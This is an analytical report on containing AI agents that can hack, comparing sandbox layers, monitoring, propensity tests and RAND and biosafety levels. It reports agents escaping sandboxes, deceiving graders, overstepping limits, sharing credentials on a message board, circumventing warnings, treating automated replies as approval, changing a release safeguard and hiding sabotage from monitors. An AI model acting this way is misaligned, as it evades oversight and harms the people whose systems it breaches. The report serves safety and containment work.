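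OpenAI tested its new monitoring system, which examines a model's reasoning and actions, on recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. The agents did not breach Hugging Face until more than 30 hours later. Under rules OpenAI published in August, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, which would have left more than a day before the breach. This is a generous test, because OpenAI expanded the system after learning what the agents had done. The July alerts had also shown that staff can misjudge a correct warning.

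The September incident is a fairer test, since nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed. According to ynet, there was confusion over whether the run had to end, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after acknowledging the alert. Detection took roughly a tenth of the total time. The 35-second shutdown that OpenAI announced in November shortens the final step, but only once a person or an automatic rule triggers it.

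Greater skill also shortens the delay a barrier provides. Suppose a barrier holds today's agent for four hours and its successor works ten times as fast. The successor needs 24 minutes, which is less than the hour that OpenAI's rules allow for an alert and a decision. People are unlikely to speed up nearly as much, so the same barrier gives less protection each year unless operators automate the shutdown decision. They would then have to accept more interruptions from false alarms.

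Defenders can start responding to an attempted breach only once they can see it. CoSAI wants containment that "fails loudly", with alerts for blocked connections, repeated violations and any attempt to alter the sandbox's settings. If a barrier blocks an agent silently, the agent can keep trying for as long as the run lasts.

CoSAI describes an Anthropic researcher's test of Mythos Preview in which a simulated user asked the model to escape its container and send a message. The model succeeded, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email while in a park. Anthropic noted that the model had not reached its own weights or any internal system. The separation between the sandbox computer and the rest of the company had limited the damage, but no alarm had alerted the researcher that the inner barrier had failed.

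### Whether more layers make things worse

Critics of layering can point out that every new barrier is also new software, with its own flaws and need for maintenance. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its hypervisor, system-call filters and gVisor were all dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. The virtual machine around Cowork also weakened another barrier by shutting out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but they cannot watch the agent live in the same way.

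OpenAI's package store is an even more awkward example. The company had introduced it partly as a protection, so that containers would not have to contact public sites directly, but the agents got out through it.

Layers can also make operators overconfident. In the calculation above, an operator who assumes that the two barriers are independent estimates an 11% chance of escape, but shared causes might make it 73%. That operator may approve a test that it would have refused with a single barrier and a realistic estimate.

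These examples went wrong in different ways. Adding a barrier makes escape no easier if the agent must still defeat all the old ones and the new one gives it no extra access. OpenAI's store did not meet this condition because it came with its own internet connection and with credentials that many agents shared. Anthropic's proxy failed to block one route, but without it the agent would have had that route and many others. The proxy was a weak barrier that Anthropic could repair without abandoning layered barriers.

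Developers can also guard against overconfidence by testing each barrier as though the others had already failed. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI did this in its autumn red-teaming. In some tests, agents started outside their sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host machine, and then tried to reach the internet. CoSAI recommends checking before every run that the sandbox blocks what it is supposed to. Such a check would probably have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

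The objection about cost is harder to answer. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In August, a significant number of its research workloads were still paused while staff moved them to the new environment. A smaller laboratory might not be able to afford every layer, but removing a shared cause is often cheaper than adding a barrier. With p at 1% and β at 10%, adding a third barrier exposed to the same shared cause lowers the chance of an escape in 1,200 runs only from 73% to 70%. Keeping two barriers and cutting β to 1% lowers it to 21%.

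## The case for counting behaviour and monitoring as well as skill

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 despite rating its hacking skill "Critical". If skill alone decided how much isolation an agent needs, nobody could run Astra outside a sealed site. OpenAI defends the release by citing how the model behaves and how closely the company watches it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment, a model's tendency to act as its developers and users intend, "the primary lever" against misbehaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer.

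The argument behind this is that skill is only one part of the risk. To cause harm outside its sandbox, an agent has to try to get out, succeed, and do so before anyone stops it. For a single run,

chance of harm = chance it tries × chance it gets out if it tries × chance nobody stops it in time

Isolation mainly lowers an agent's chance of getting out. Training and instructions lower its propensity, the chance that it tries, and monitoring raises the chance that someone stops it. The invented figures below compare two equally skilled agents.

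| Agent and set-up | Tries | Gets out if it tries | Nobody stops it | Harm per run | Harm at least once in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless, loosely watched | 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| Careful, closely watched | 0.5% | 20% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Reckless, loosely watched, stronger sandbox | 50% | 0.04% | 50% | 0.01% | 10% |

To make the reckless agent as safe as the careful one through isolation alone, the operator would need a sandbox 500 times harder to escape. Good behaviour and close monitoring could therefore replace much of the isolation, if the operator could be sure of them. But even the careful agent has a 10% chance of causing harm over 1,000 runs, because rare attempts add up.

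An agent's propensity to misbehave matters only when it acts on its own initiative. OpenAI says a model as skilled as Astra could cause severe harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised action itself. An agent that obeys a malicious user always tries to carry out the attack, and one that is told to escape during a test always tries to escape. Good behaviour reduces the risk in those cases only if the agent refuses.

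### OpenAI's evidence

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while attempting ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments described in OpenAI's August report, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with a released product's instructions and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and checks how it uses them). The baseline used the shorter, generic instructions that OpenAI gives to research models.

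OpenAI reported a drop of more than a hundredfold but did not publish the underlying rates. If the baseline were 55%, a hundredfold drop would still leave six or seven attempts in 1,200 runs. OpenAI also named the harness as Codex's in one place and ChatGPT's in another.

OpenAI also replayed some of the July runs through Codex's auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need extra permissions before they run. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Both this result and the newer monitoring system's alert more than a day before the breach come from replaying an attack that OpenAI had already studied.

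OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second copy of the answer planted in a nearby system outside the task. Reaching that copy took about as much work as solving one of the easier tasks. With maximum reasoning and no cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

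OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test, although training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra also did better than Sol in the company's other tests, but its results varied widely. When a warning or an access restriction blocked it, Astra looked for a way around in 19% of runs.

### Different tests, opposite rankings

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would mount a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people use. The tests simulated difficult cyber evaluations in which earlier attempts at the task had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra's cyber classifiers were switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried the attack through to the end in 29.2%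 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, planted system | Substantial attack on it | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI, warnings and restrictions | Looking for a way around | 64% | 19% |
| OpenAI, auto-review refusals | Retrying or bypassing the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| OpenAI, simulated internal coding work | Serious misbehaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |
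| AISI, simulated supply chain | Completed attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Part of the reversal may come from AISI counting completed attacks, which require skill as well as an attempt. A more skilled model could complete more attacks without being more inclined to attempt them. But AISI also saw Astra carry out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A developer who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have ranked Astra as the safer model on every test.

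Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An automatic "no" might have prevented some of these attacks.

The result is harder to interpret because it comes from a simulation. Other language models generated the responses to everything Astra did, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real systems. However, the models in Anthropic's incidents mistakenly described parts of their environment as simulated.

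### How difficulty, length and instructions change propensity

AISI's test also shows how strongly a single instruction can affect behaviour. In results that OpenAI published with the model, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when AISI ruled the internet out more explicitly. These figures presumably come from an earlier version of the test than the 29.2% figure. An operator could get much of this thirtyfold reduction by writing a clearer sentence, although two attacks still happened under clear instructions.

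OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, and says that training to address this kept one model aligned for longer. An operator who relies on an instruction therefore has to test it over runs as long as the real ones.

Persistence can also lead to escape attempts. In OpenAI's account, discussed on the blog thezvi, a model trained to work for long periods without giving up sometimes tried to get out of its sandbox when it reached the sandbox's limits. In the July incident, too, the agents that looked for other routes were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had ever solved.

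Average rates can understate the risk of escape when an agent tries most often in the runs where it is most likely to succeed. Suppose 99% of an agent's tasks are ordinary. It tries to escape in 0.01% of those, and 1% of such attempts would succeed. The other 1% of tasks are impossible. It tries to escape in half of those, and 20% of the attempts succeed because it works longer and harder. Multiplying the average chance of trying (0.51%) by the average chance of success (1.19%) gives an escape in about 1 run in 16,000. The true figure is about 1 in 1,000, because nearly all the attempts happen during the impossible tasks, where the success rate is higher.

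Rare misbehaviour also becomes a problem when an agent does many runs. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. At Astra's rate of about 1 in 1,600, a company running 10,000 such tasks a day would expect about six serious cases daily. Most would have nothing to do with escaping. In one example, Astra changed a safeguard that prevented unreviewed code from going live, because the user had asked for an emergency release. Although Astra had fewer flagged runs than Sol, it searched for credentials more often, which is worrying given how the July agents used the credentials they found.

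### When the agent recognises the test

A propensity test is useful only if the agent would behave the same way outside it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated coding runs, against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked whether this explained Astra's better record by looking only at tasks where neither model showed such awareness. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where a model put its awareness into words.

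Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at maximum reasoning. Because of this, and because it had only three days to test the model, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

Tests are hard to disguise from an agent. In April AISI reported on an agent it had run in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A test realistic enough to pass for real work may need real systems around it, which brings back the danger that containment is meant to remove.

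### Which safeguards a test has to remove

The most obvious objection to OpenAI's evidence is that the runs that went wrong lacked production safeguards, as do most tests of hacking skill. A hundredfold improvement under production conditions therefore least benefits the agents that most need containment.

Some safeguards can stay on during a hacking test, however. A classifier that blocks hacking would spoil the test, but a clear rule about which systems are in scope would still let the agent show everything it can do against the permitted target. So would a monitor that watches the run and intervenes only to stop it. In July, OpenAI's reasoning monitors mostly covered employees' coding work and left out much of its research. In August, OpenAI extended them to all uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, and paused work that did not meet its new security requirements.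 It also promised to recommend security controls for outside testers.

The objection is therefore weaker than it was in July, at least at OpenAI. It still applies to whatever part of the hundredfold drop came from features that a skill test has to leave out. OpenAI has not separated the effect of the instructions from that of the harness. AISI's comparison is more useful here because it changed only the instructions about scope.

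### Reading a model's reasoning

Current frontier models write out reasoning before they act, so a second model can read it for signs of trouble and detect an intention before the agent carries it out. This monitoring worked well on the July agents, whose reasoning was very explicit about their attempts to deceive the automated graders.

OpenAI reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less of it and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at length, but on some tasks its stated reasons still leave out what influenced its answer. The monitor's success on the replayed July runs may therefore overstate how well it would do with Astra.

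Monitors can read an agent's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though some of this improvement came from quirks of the tests. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions, as OpenAI's production system does, generally did worse on Astra. OpenAI thinks highly destructive actions would usually be visible without any reasoning. An escape from a sandbox usually takes many commands, so less informative reasoning may matter less for containment than for spotting an agent that quietly does its work badly.

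When OpenAI instructed Astra to hide sabotage from its monitors, the model sometimes kept the production system from raising its most urgent alert, although a stricter monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of the sabotage. Nobody has reported Astra doing this unprompted in real work. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it." A model that can underperform undetected could lower its own skill scores, and a containment rule based on those scores would then assign it too weak a sandbox.

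OpenAI says it will not accept further losses in its ability to monitor models beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Its most skilled released model currently appears better behaved than its predecessor in the company's own tests, but is harder to check. Skill and monitoring are linked, so people writing a containment rule cannot assume that a monitor that worked on one model will work equally well on the next. AISI similarly said of Astra that sandboxing and monitoring may both be needed, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

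### Why an imperfect monitor still helps

Supporters of monitoring reply that an imperfect monitor can still be valuable if it is one requirement among several. This is correct as long as the other requirements stay in place. A monitor that misses 30% of escapes still prevents 70% of the harm. But if the operator weakens the sandbox because the monitor is there, and escapes become ten times as likely, the overall risk is three times what it was with the original sandbox and no monitor. This calculation assumes that the monitor's failures are independent of the sandbox's.

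Weaker isolation can also make the monitor less effective, because it leaves staff less time to respond. If an agent can send out a stolen password in its first minute, an alert in the fifteenth minute comes too late to stop it. Auto-review avoids this delay by checking commands before they run, but it covers only commands that need extra permissions.

The value of human defenders is also largely untested. AISI's Zero Energy range had no security team, so Astra's perfect record there shows that it could break in but not whether anyone would have caught it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a warning from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The results also don't show that such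 a team would catch it.

### What would justify weaker isolation

Suppose a company wants to move a skilled agent from a sandbox with a 0.1% chance of escape per attempt to a more convenient one with a 10% chance, while keeping monitoring the same. The move increases the risk unless the agent tries to escape at most a hundredth as often as the earlier agent for which the company chose the stricter sandbox. If the earlier agent tried in half of its hardest runs, the new one can try in no more than 0.5% of equally hard runs.

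To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 600 such runs with no attempts. AISI's result with explicit instructions, 2 attacks in 500 runs, would not be enough, because the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%. The runs would have to use the same instructions and tools as the real work, and include impossible tasks, long working times and partly blocked routes, since those conditions produced the attempts in 2026. The agents must also be unable to leave messages for one another, or the runs would not be independent.

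The company would need similar evidence for its monitor. It could stage escape attempts without warning the staff on duty, then measure how many the staff stopped and how quickly. The result should hold when the agent's reasoning is short or missing. The company would need to repeat the tests after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools, because each can change how the agent tends to behave.

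Even then, it would be sensible to loosen isolation in stages. OpenAI did something similar with the persistent model that tried to leave its sandbox. It had given the model only limited, monitored access, so it could pause the model, build new tests from the failures, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access under monitoring. That approach relies on the first failures being small. This is a reasonable assumption for a coding assistant, but not for an agent that can attack a hospital's network from its first hour online.

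Evidence that an agent behaves badly should affect its containment sooner than evidence that it behaves well. One clear escape attempt is enough to show that an agent needs stronger containment, but hundreds of runs without one show only that attempts are rare under the conditions tested. On present evidence, a containment rule could reasonably require more isolation for an agent with a propensity for reckless behaviour. The case for requiring less isolation for a well-behaved agent is much weaker, particularly when testers have removed its safeguards.

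### Who would check the evidence

A developer saves money and time if its agent qualifies for weaker isolation, so the developer's own tests should not be enough to qualify it. Most of the favourable evidence about Astra comes from OpenAI, and the least favourable result in the table above came from an outside tester.

Outside checking has begun on a small scale. Two employees of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices over six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigation's conclusions, except where noted. Such a visit can establish what happened in one incident, but it is too short to estimate a rate of 1 in 200 under many conditions.

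The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. METR proposes that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data. This access would also let the researchers repeat a developer's propensity tests and add conditions the developer had not thought of.

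AISI could check the monitors, since it already attacks frontier companies' internal monitoring systems to find weaknesses. It would need access to the exact system in use, including the staff who respond to alerts, because in both June and September OpenAI's tools issued alerts well before anyone stopped the agents.

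## Weight-security levels and biosafety levels as templates

A rule that ties containment to hacking skill needs fixed levels, and two existing scales could serve as templates. Weight-security levels rank an AI company's defences by the strongest attacker they should stop, and biosafety levels rank laboratories by the organisms and procedures they can safely handle. Neither scale was designed for agents that hack, so anyone who borrows from them has to check which parts apply.

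### Five classes of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examines how to stop thieves from copying a frontier model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of its safeguards. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the resources they can put into a single operation. The table follows the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

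| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist | One person with limited professional skill, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 people with varied expertise, a year | $10 million |
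| OC5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop a crime syndicate or an insider. RAND promises less for SL5, saying only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most OC5 operations.

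To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked the experts how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. It generally put a defence into the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it blocks. A cyber ladder could copy this procedure, because it gives a reason for every requirement and shows which ones to revisit when attackers improve.

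Three of RAND's requirements show how the levels tighten.

| Level | Updates on production systems | Independent layers of defence | Example limit on data leaving the protected system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases | No number set | None |
| SL2 | Within 21 days | No number set | None |
| SL3 | Within seven days, if critical | Two | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, where staff may run any code near them |
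| SL4 | As SL3 | Four | 5% of the weights' size a year over all connections, with hardware enforcing the limit |
| SL5 | As SL3 | Eight | Isolated network, several people approve every transfer, at most 50 GB a month |

RAND counts a layer as independent only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, RAND treats the whole system as having failed. Few operators apply a test this strict. OpenAI's July set-up would have failed it because of the shared package store.

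The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected it to require help from the national security community. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres. A cyber ladder is likely to show the same pattern, with firm agreement about the lower tiers and little evidence about the highest.

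### Rating the agent as the attacker

RAND leaves each company to decide which level its models need, based on which attackers it is worried about. A simple way to choose a containment level is to treat the agent itself as the attacker. The operator finds the attacker class that best matches what the agent can do and applies the level with the same number.

In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra, for example, found and exploited several zero-days in current software but solved none of the challenges in the top difficulty class. RAND tells defenders at SL3 to assume that attackers may have zero-days, so an operator could reasonably rate Astra as OC3 and contain it at SL3. The operator would then have to install critical updates on production machines within a week, maintain two independent layers, keep the machines free of less secure work, and hire an elite outside team to attack the design with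 full access to the code.

These rules would have caught some of the faults in OpenAI's environment in July. OpenAI's agents took over internal systems on 19 July through a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks, longer than the seven-day limit allows. RAND also forbids staff to share accounts even at SL1, and OpenAI's workloads shared one set of credentials for the package store. A written tier would have given somebody a clear reason to stop the tests until staff had repaired both faults.

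Matching by cost would give a misleading answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, the OC1 budget of $1,000 buys five runs, and the OC3 budget of $1 million buys about 5,950, or roughly 92,000 hours of work. Ten professionals working 160 hours a month for six months would put in 9,600 hours. The comparison is crude, since copies of one agent repeat much of each other's work, but it suggests that the class definitions are based on a closer link between money and skill than now exists with AI. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND work, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. This affects the security levels themselves, because a defence designed to stop amateurs may no longer stop them a year later.

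A rater should therefore assign an agent's level based on its test results, and rate it again as the budget per task grows. Estimating a new model's skill before those tests is a separate problem.

### An insider with an expert's skill

RAND's outside attackers in OC1 to OC3 start without access to the organisation and spend much of their effort trying to get it. An AI agent starts inside, with permission to run code. RAND also considers insiders, but describes them as people with a lot of access and much less expertise or money than a crime syndicate. An agent such as Astra has the insider's position and something close to the syndicate's skill. Among RAND's attackers, only a state might have both, by recruiting or planting an expert employee.

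This causes the most trouble at the lower levels. If an operator rates a modest agent as OC2 and contains it at SL2, the defences will be designed only for outside attackers. RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders altogether, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Operators therefore need measures against insiders at every level for any agent that can run code.

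Some of those measures transfer well. RAND wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. It also suggests honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm when opened, though it admits that many experts doubt the value of honeypots. Reporting channels also transfer. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking secrets, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. OpenAI's staff likewise saw agents using the package store as a message board weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

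Other insider measures have no obvious counterpart for AI agents. Background checks draw on years of a person's conduct, but a new model has been tested for only a few weeks. RAND also recommends telling staff that the company monitors their use of the weights, which relies partly on their fear of prosecution. An agent that knows about a monitor may only learn how to avoid it.

### Many copies

A class describes one operation, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the chance that one will succeed. RAND's rules also depend on employees not working together against their employer. In one of its examples, a company lets approved researchers run any code near the weights, but limits each to 1 GB of output a month and caps the number of accounts at 50. One dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a 1 TB model. If the holders of all 50 accounts cooperated, they could remove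 600 GB in a year.

Fifty employees are very unlikely to conspire in this way, but fifty copies of an agent might do so without prior agreement, since they have the same training and may be stuck on the same kind of task. In July, OpenAI's agents passed credentials to one another through a shared message board. A cyber ladder should therefore set limits for the whole group of agents that can reach one another, including agents in later runs that can read what earlier ones left behind. It should also account for the group when rating the attacker, so that a hundred copies with a shared message board are in a higher class than one copy, although nobody has measured how much higher.

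### Short commands

Limits on output work against theft because the weights are large. If a limit lets out 5% of a 1 TB model a year, removing all of it would take 20 years. RAND warns that a thief might need much less than the whole model. A compressed copy that stores each number in 4 bits still works fairly well, and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. If the original uses 16 bits per number, the two together reduce 1 TB to about 63 GB, which could leave in 15 months. RAND therefore advises companies to assume the useful size is at most a tenth of the real size. With that margin, the limit is a good defence against an agent that tries to copy itself out.

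A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to stop an agent from attacking someone else. RAND's example of a slow connection for SL3 allows 400 KB an hour. If a typical command takes 200 bytes, an agent could send 2,000 commands an hour to a machine on the internet. On 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets. At an assumed 100 bytes each, the agents could send them all over the same connection in about 14 minutes. The SL4 limit doesn't help either, because 5% of 1 TB a year is 137 MB a day.

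RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, even for protecting weights. Some considered them very useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The case for them is much weaker for containment, because a few hundred bytes can be enough to cause harm.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues faced a similar problem when they extended RAND's levels from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind better models. A researcher can give away an insight in a short conversation, so measuring the volume of data doesn't help. They rely mainly on compartments, which limit how much any one person or system knows. At their fourth level, encryption separates the compartments, the operating system stops even privileged users in one compartment from reading files in another, and staff remove shared resources as far as possible.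 For agents, this would mean a separate environment for each task, with no shared package store and only the credentials the task needs. An agent could still send out a short message, but it would have fewer secrets to include and fewer helpers to read it.

Two of RAND's SL4 measures also deal with the kind of data that leaves, rather than the amount. In one, the security team defines a small set of normal communications, and anything outside the set raises an alert. In the other, changes to the code that guards the weights must wait at least 24 hours before anyone can approve them. A tester could adapt the delay by holding every output of a hacking test for a day before it leaves the site. This would make an agent useless for working alongside people, but a test only has to produce a score, so the wait would often matter little.

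Neither measure helps if the operator leaves another route open. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged that even OC1 attackers could exploit misconfigurations and exposed credentials, because success depends mostly on the defender's mistakes. Anthropic's models broke into real companies using little more than such weaknesses. The lowest tier of a cyber ladder therefore needs a check that the sandbox is closed.

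### Biosafety levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health first published *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* in 1984. The manual ranks four biosafety levels by how well they protect staff, the environment and the community. Each level combines working practices, safety equipment and building features.

| Level | Typical organisms | Practices | Equipment | Building |
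|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well understood, not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Standard hygiene and handling | Open bench, basic protective clothing | Sink for washing hands |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, warning signs, care with needles | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or create droplets | Steriliser available for waste |
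| BSL-3 | Serious or fatal if inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Controlled access, staff decontaminate all waste | Safety cabinet for all open work | Two sets of self-closing doors, air flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Often fatal, usually without vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Staff change clothes on entry, shower on exit and decontaminate everything that leaves | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply | Separate building or isolated zone with its own air and waste systems |

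A BSL-3 laboratory needs stricter working practices and directional airflow as well as a better cabinet. Proposals for containing agents tend to focus on the sandbox, which is the equivalent of the cabinet. But in the incidents of 2026, practices failed at least as often as sandboxes did. OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after they had traced an intrusion to it, and Anthropic and its partner each misunderstood who was responsible for the network. A tier for agents should specify the type of virtual machine, who checks the environment before a run, and who must stop the run after an alert.

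The manual also has a rule for poorly understood organisms. According to a North Dakota State University chart of the levels, BSL-4 covers agents closely related to a known BSL-4 organism until data justify another level, as well as related agents whose risk of transmission is unknown. A developer could likewise start the successor to a highly skilled model at the strictest containment level and move it down if evidence justifies doing so.

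### Risk groups and the work being done

An organism's risk group is based on how serious a disease it causes, how easily it spreads and whether treatment exists, while a biosafety level describes the precautions for a particular piece of work. The University of Illinois writes in its guidance that the two "correlate with but do not equate to" each other. A risk assessment determines how closely they match in a given case.

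HIV, which US guidelines place in Risk Group 3, shows the difference. Staff may test patients' blood for it in a BSL-2 laboratory. They may also grow research quantities of the virus there, but must use BSL-3 practices and equipment. Industrial quantities require a full BSL-3 laboratory. The requirements differ because the procedures expose people to very different amounts of the virus.

The same distinction would improve a cyber ladder. An agent's measured skill corresponds to its risk group, and each use of the agent needs its own level. Even an agent with expert hacking skill can do little harm if it is summarising documents and has no command line. Using the same agent is far more dangerous when testers remove its refusals, give it attack tools and tell it to escape. The assessment should also include token budget, number of copies and network access, for the same reason that a biosafety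 assessment includes the quantity of virus. A ladder that assigned one tier to each model would contain the summariser too tightly or the escape test too loosely.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

Laboratories often assumed that an organism's risk group directly determined the laboratory level it required. In a draft of the fourth edition of its biosafety manual, the World Health Organization (WHO) admits that earlier editions had led people to believe this. WHO explains that the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on how competent the staff are.

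The final edition, published in 2020, replaced the four levels with core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for riskier work, and maximum containment for a small amount of the most dangerous work. A laboratory chooses among them by assessing how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. This suits countries where a hospital may lack the money to run extensive ventilation equipment but can train its staff well.

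CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* keeps its biosafety levels, but its foreword similarly calls risk assessment based on the planned procedure the manual's core principle. The reason given is that no single document could list every combination of risks and precautions.

Critics of a cyber ladder could argue that if biologists found fixed levels too crude after decades of experience with organisms that change slowly, fixed tiers look even less promising for agents that improve every few months. A tier written for containers and virtual machines may also not suit next year's software.

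But a risk assessment depends on the judgment of the people who make it, and they may have a reason to reach a convenient answer. AISI, for example, relied on an outdated assessment of internet access in its cyber tests until agents attacked real targets. A fixed tier that barred internet access above a stated skill level would have made AISI reconsider that access earlier. Outsiders can also check a tier more easily, because they only need to compare the sandbox with a list, while judging an assessment requires much of the assessor's knowledge.

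The sensible compromise is to use a tier as a minimum that the assessment can raise. Lowering it should require agreement from someone outside the project. Biologists can be more flexible because they usually know the organism and the procedure better than a developer knows a new model and the tasks it will perform.

### Escapes from licensed laboratories

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out on a farm in Surrey, England, a few miles from a site at Pirbright where two organisations worked with the virus. The Institute for Animal Health did research and diagnosis for the government, and the company Merial made vaccines. Both were licensed for the highest British category of animal pathogen. The infected cattle had a 1960s strain that no longer circulated in animals but was in use at the site.

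Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the probable route. Merial grew the virus in large volumes and treated its waste water with acid, which did not necessarily kill all of it. The water then flowed through an old, leaking drain to a second treatment plant, which the institute ran. Live virus probably reached the surrounding soil, perhaps helped by unusually heavy rain, and lorries from building work on the site carried contaminated mud onto the public road. The disease reached eight premises before the authorities stopped it.

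The virus escaped through drains that both organisations used and that each could regard as partly the other's problem. The laboratories' doors, cabinets and air filters had little to do with the outbreak. People at the site had worried about the drains for several years without agreeing on who should pay for the work. Merial's first treatment was allowed to be imperfect because a second one followed, which made the pipe between the two treatments part of the containment. OpenAI's package store was a similar weak point, a shared service that let agents get around the other barriers.

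Several other escapes began with a mistake about what was in a sample or how to handle it. A student in Singapore caught SARS in 2003 while studying a different virus, because poor procedures had contaminated his material. Later that year, a scientist in Taipei was infected while cleaning up spilled waste in a laboratory at the highest biosafety level. In Beijing in 2004, researchers moved SARS virus to an ordinary laboratory, believing it was dead. Nine people fell ill in the resulting outbreak, and one died. CDC staff made a similar mistake in 2014, when they sent anthrax to laboratories with weaker precautions because they thought they had killed it. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none became ill.

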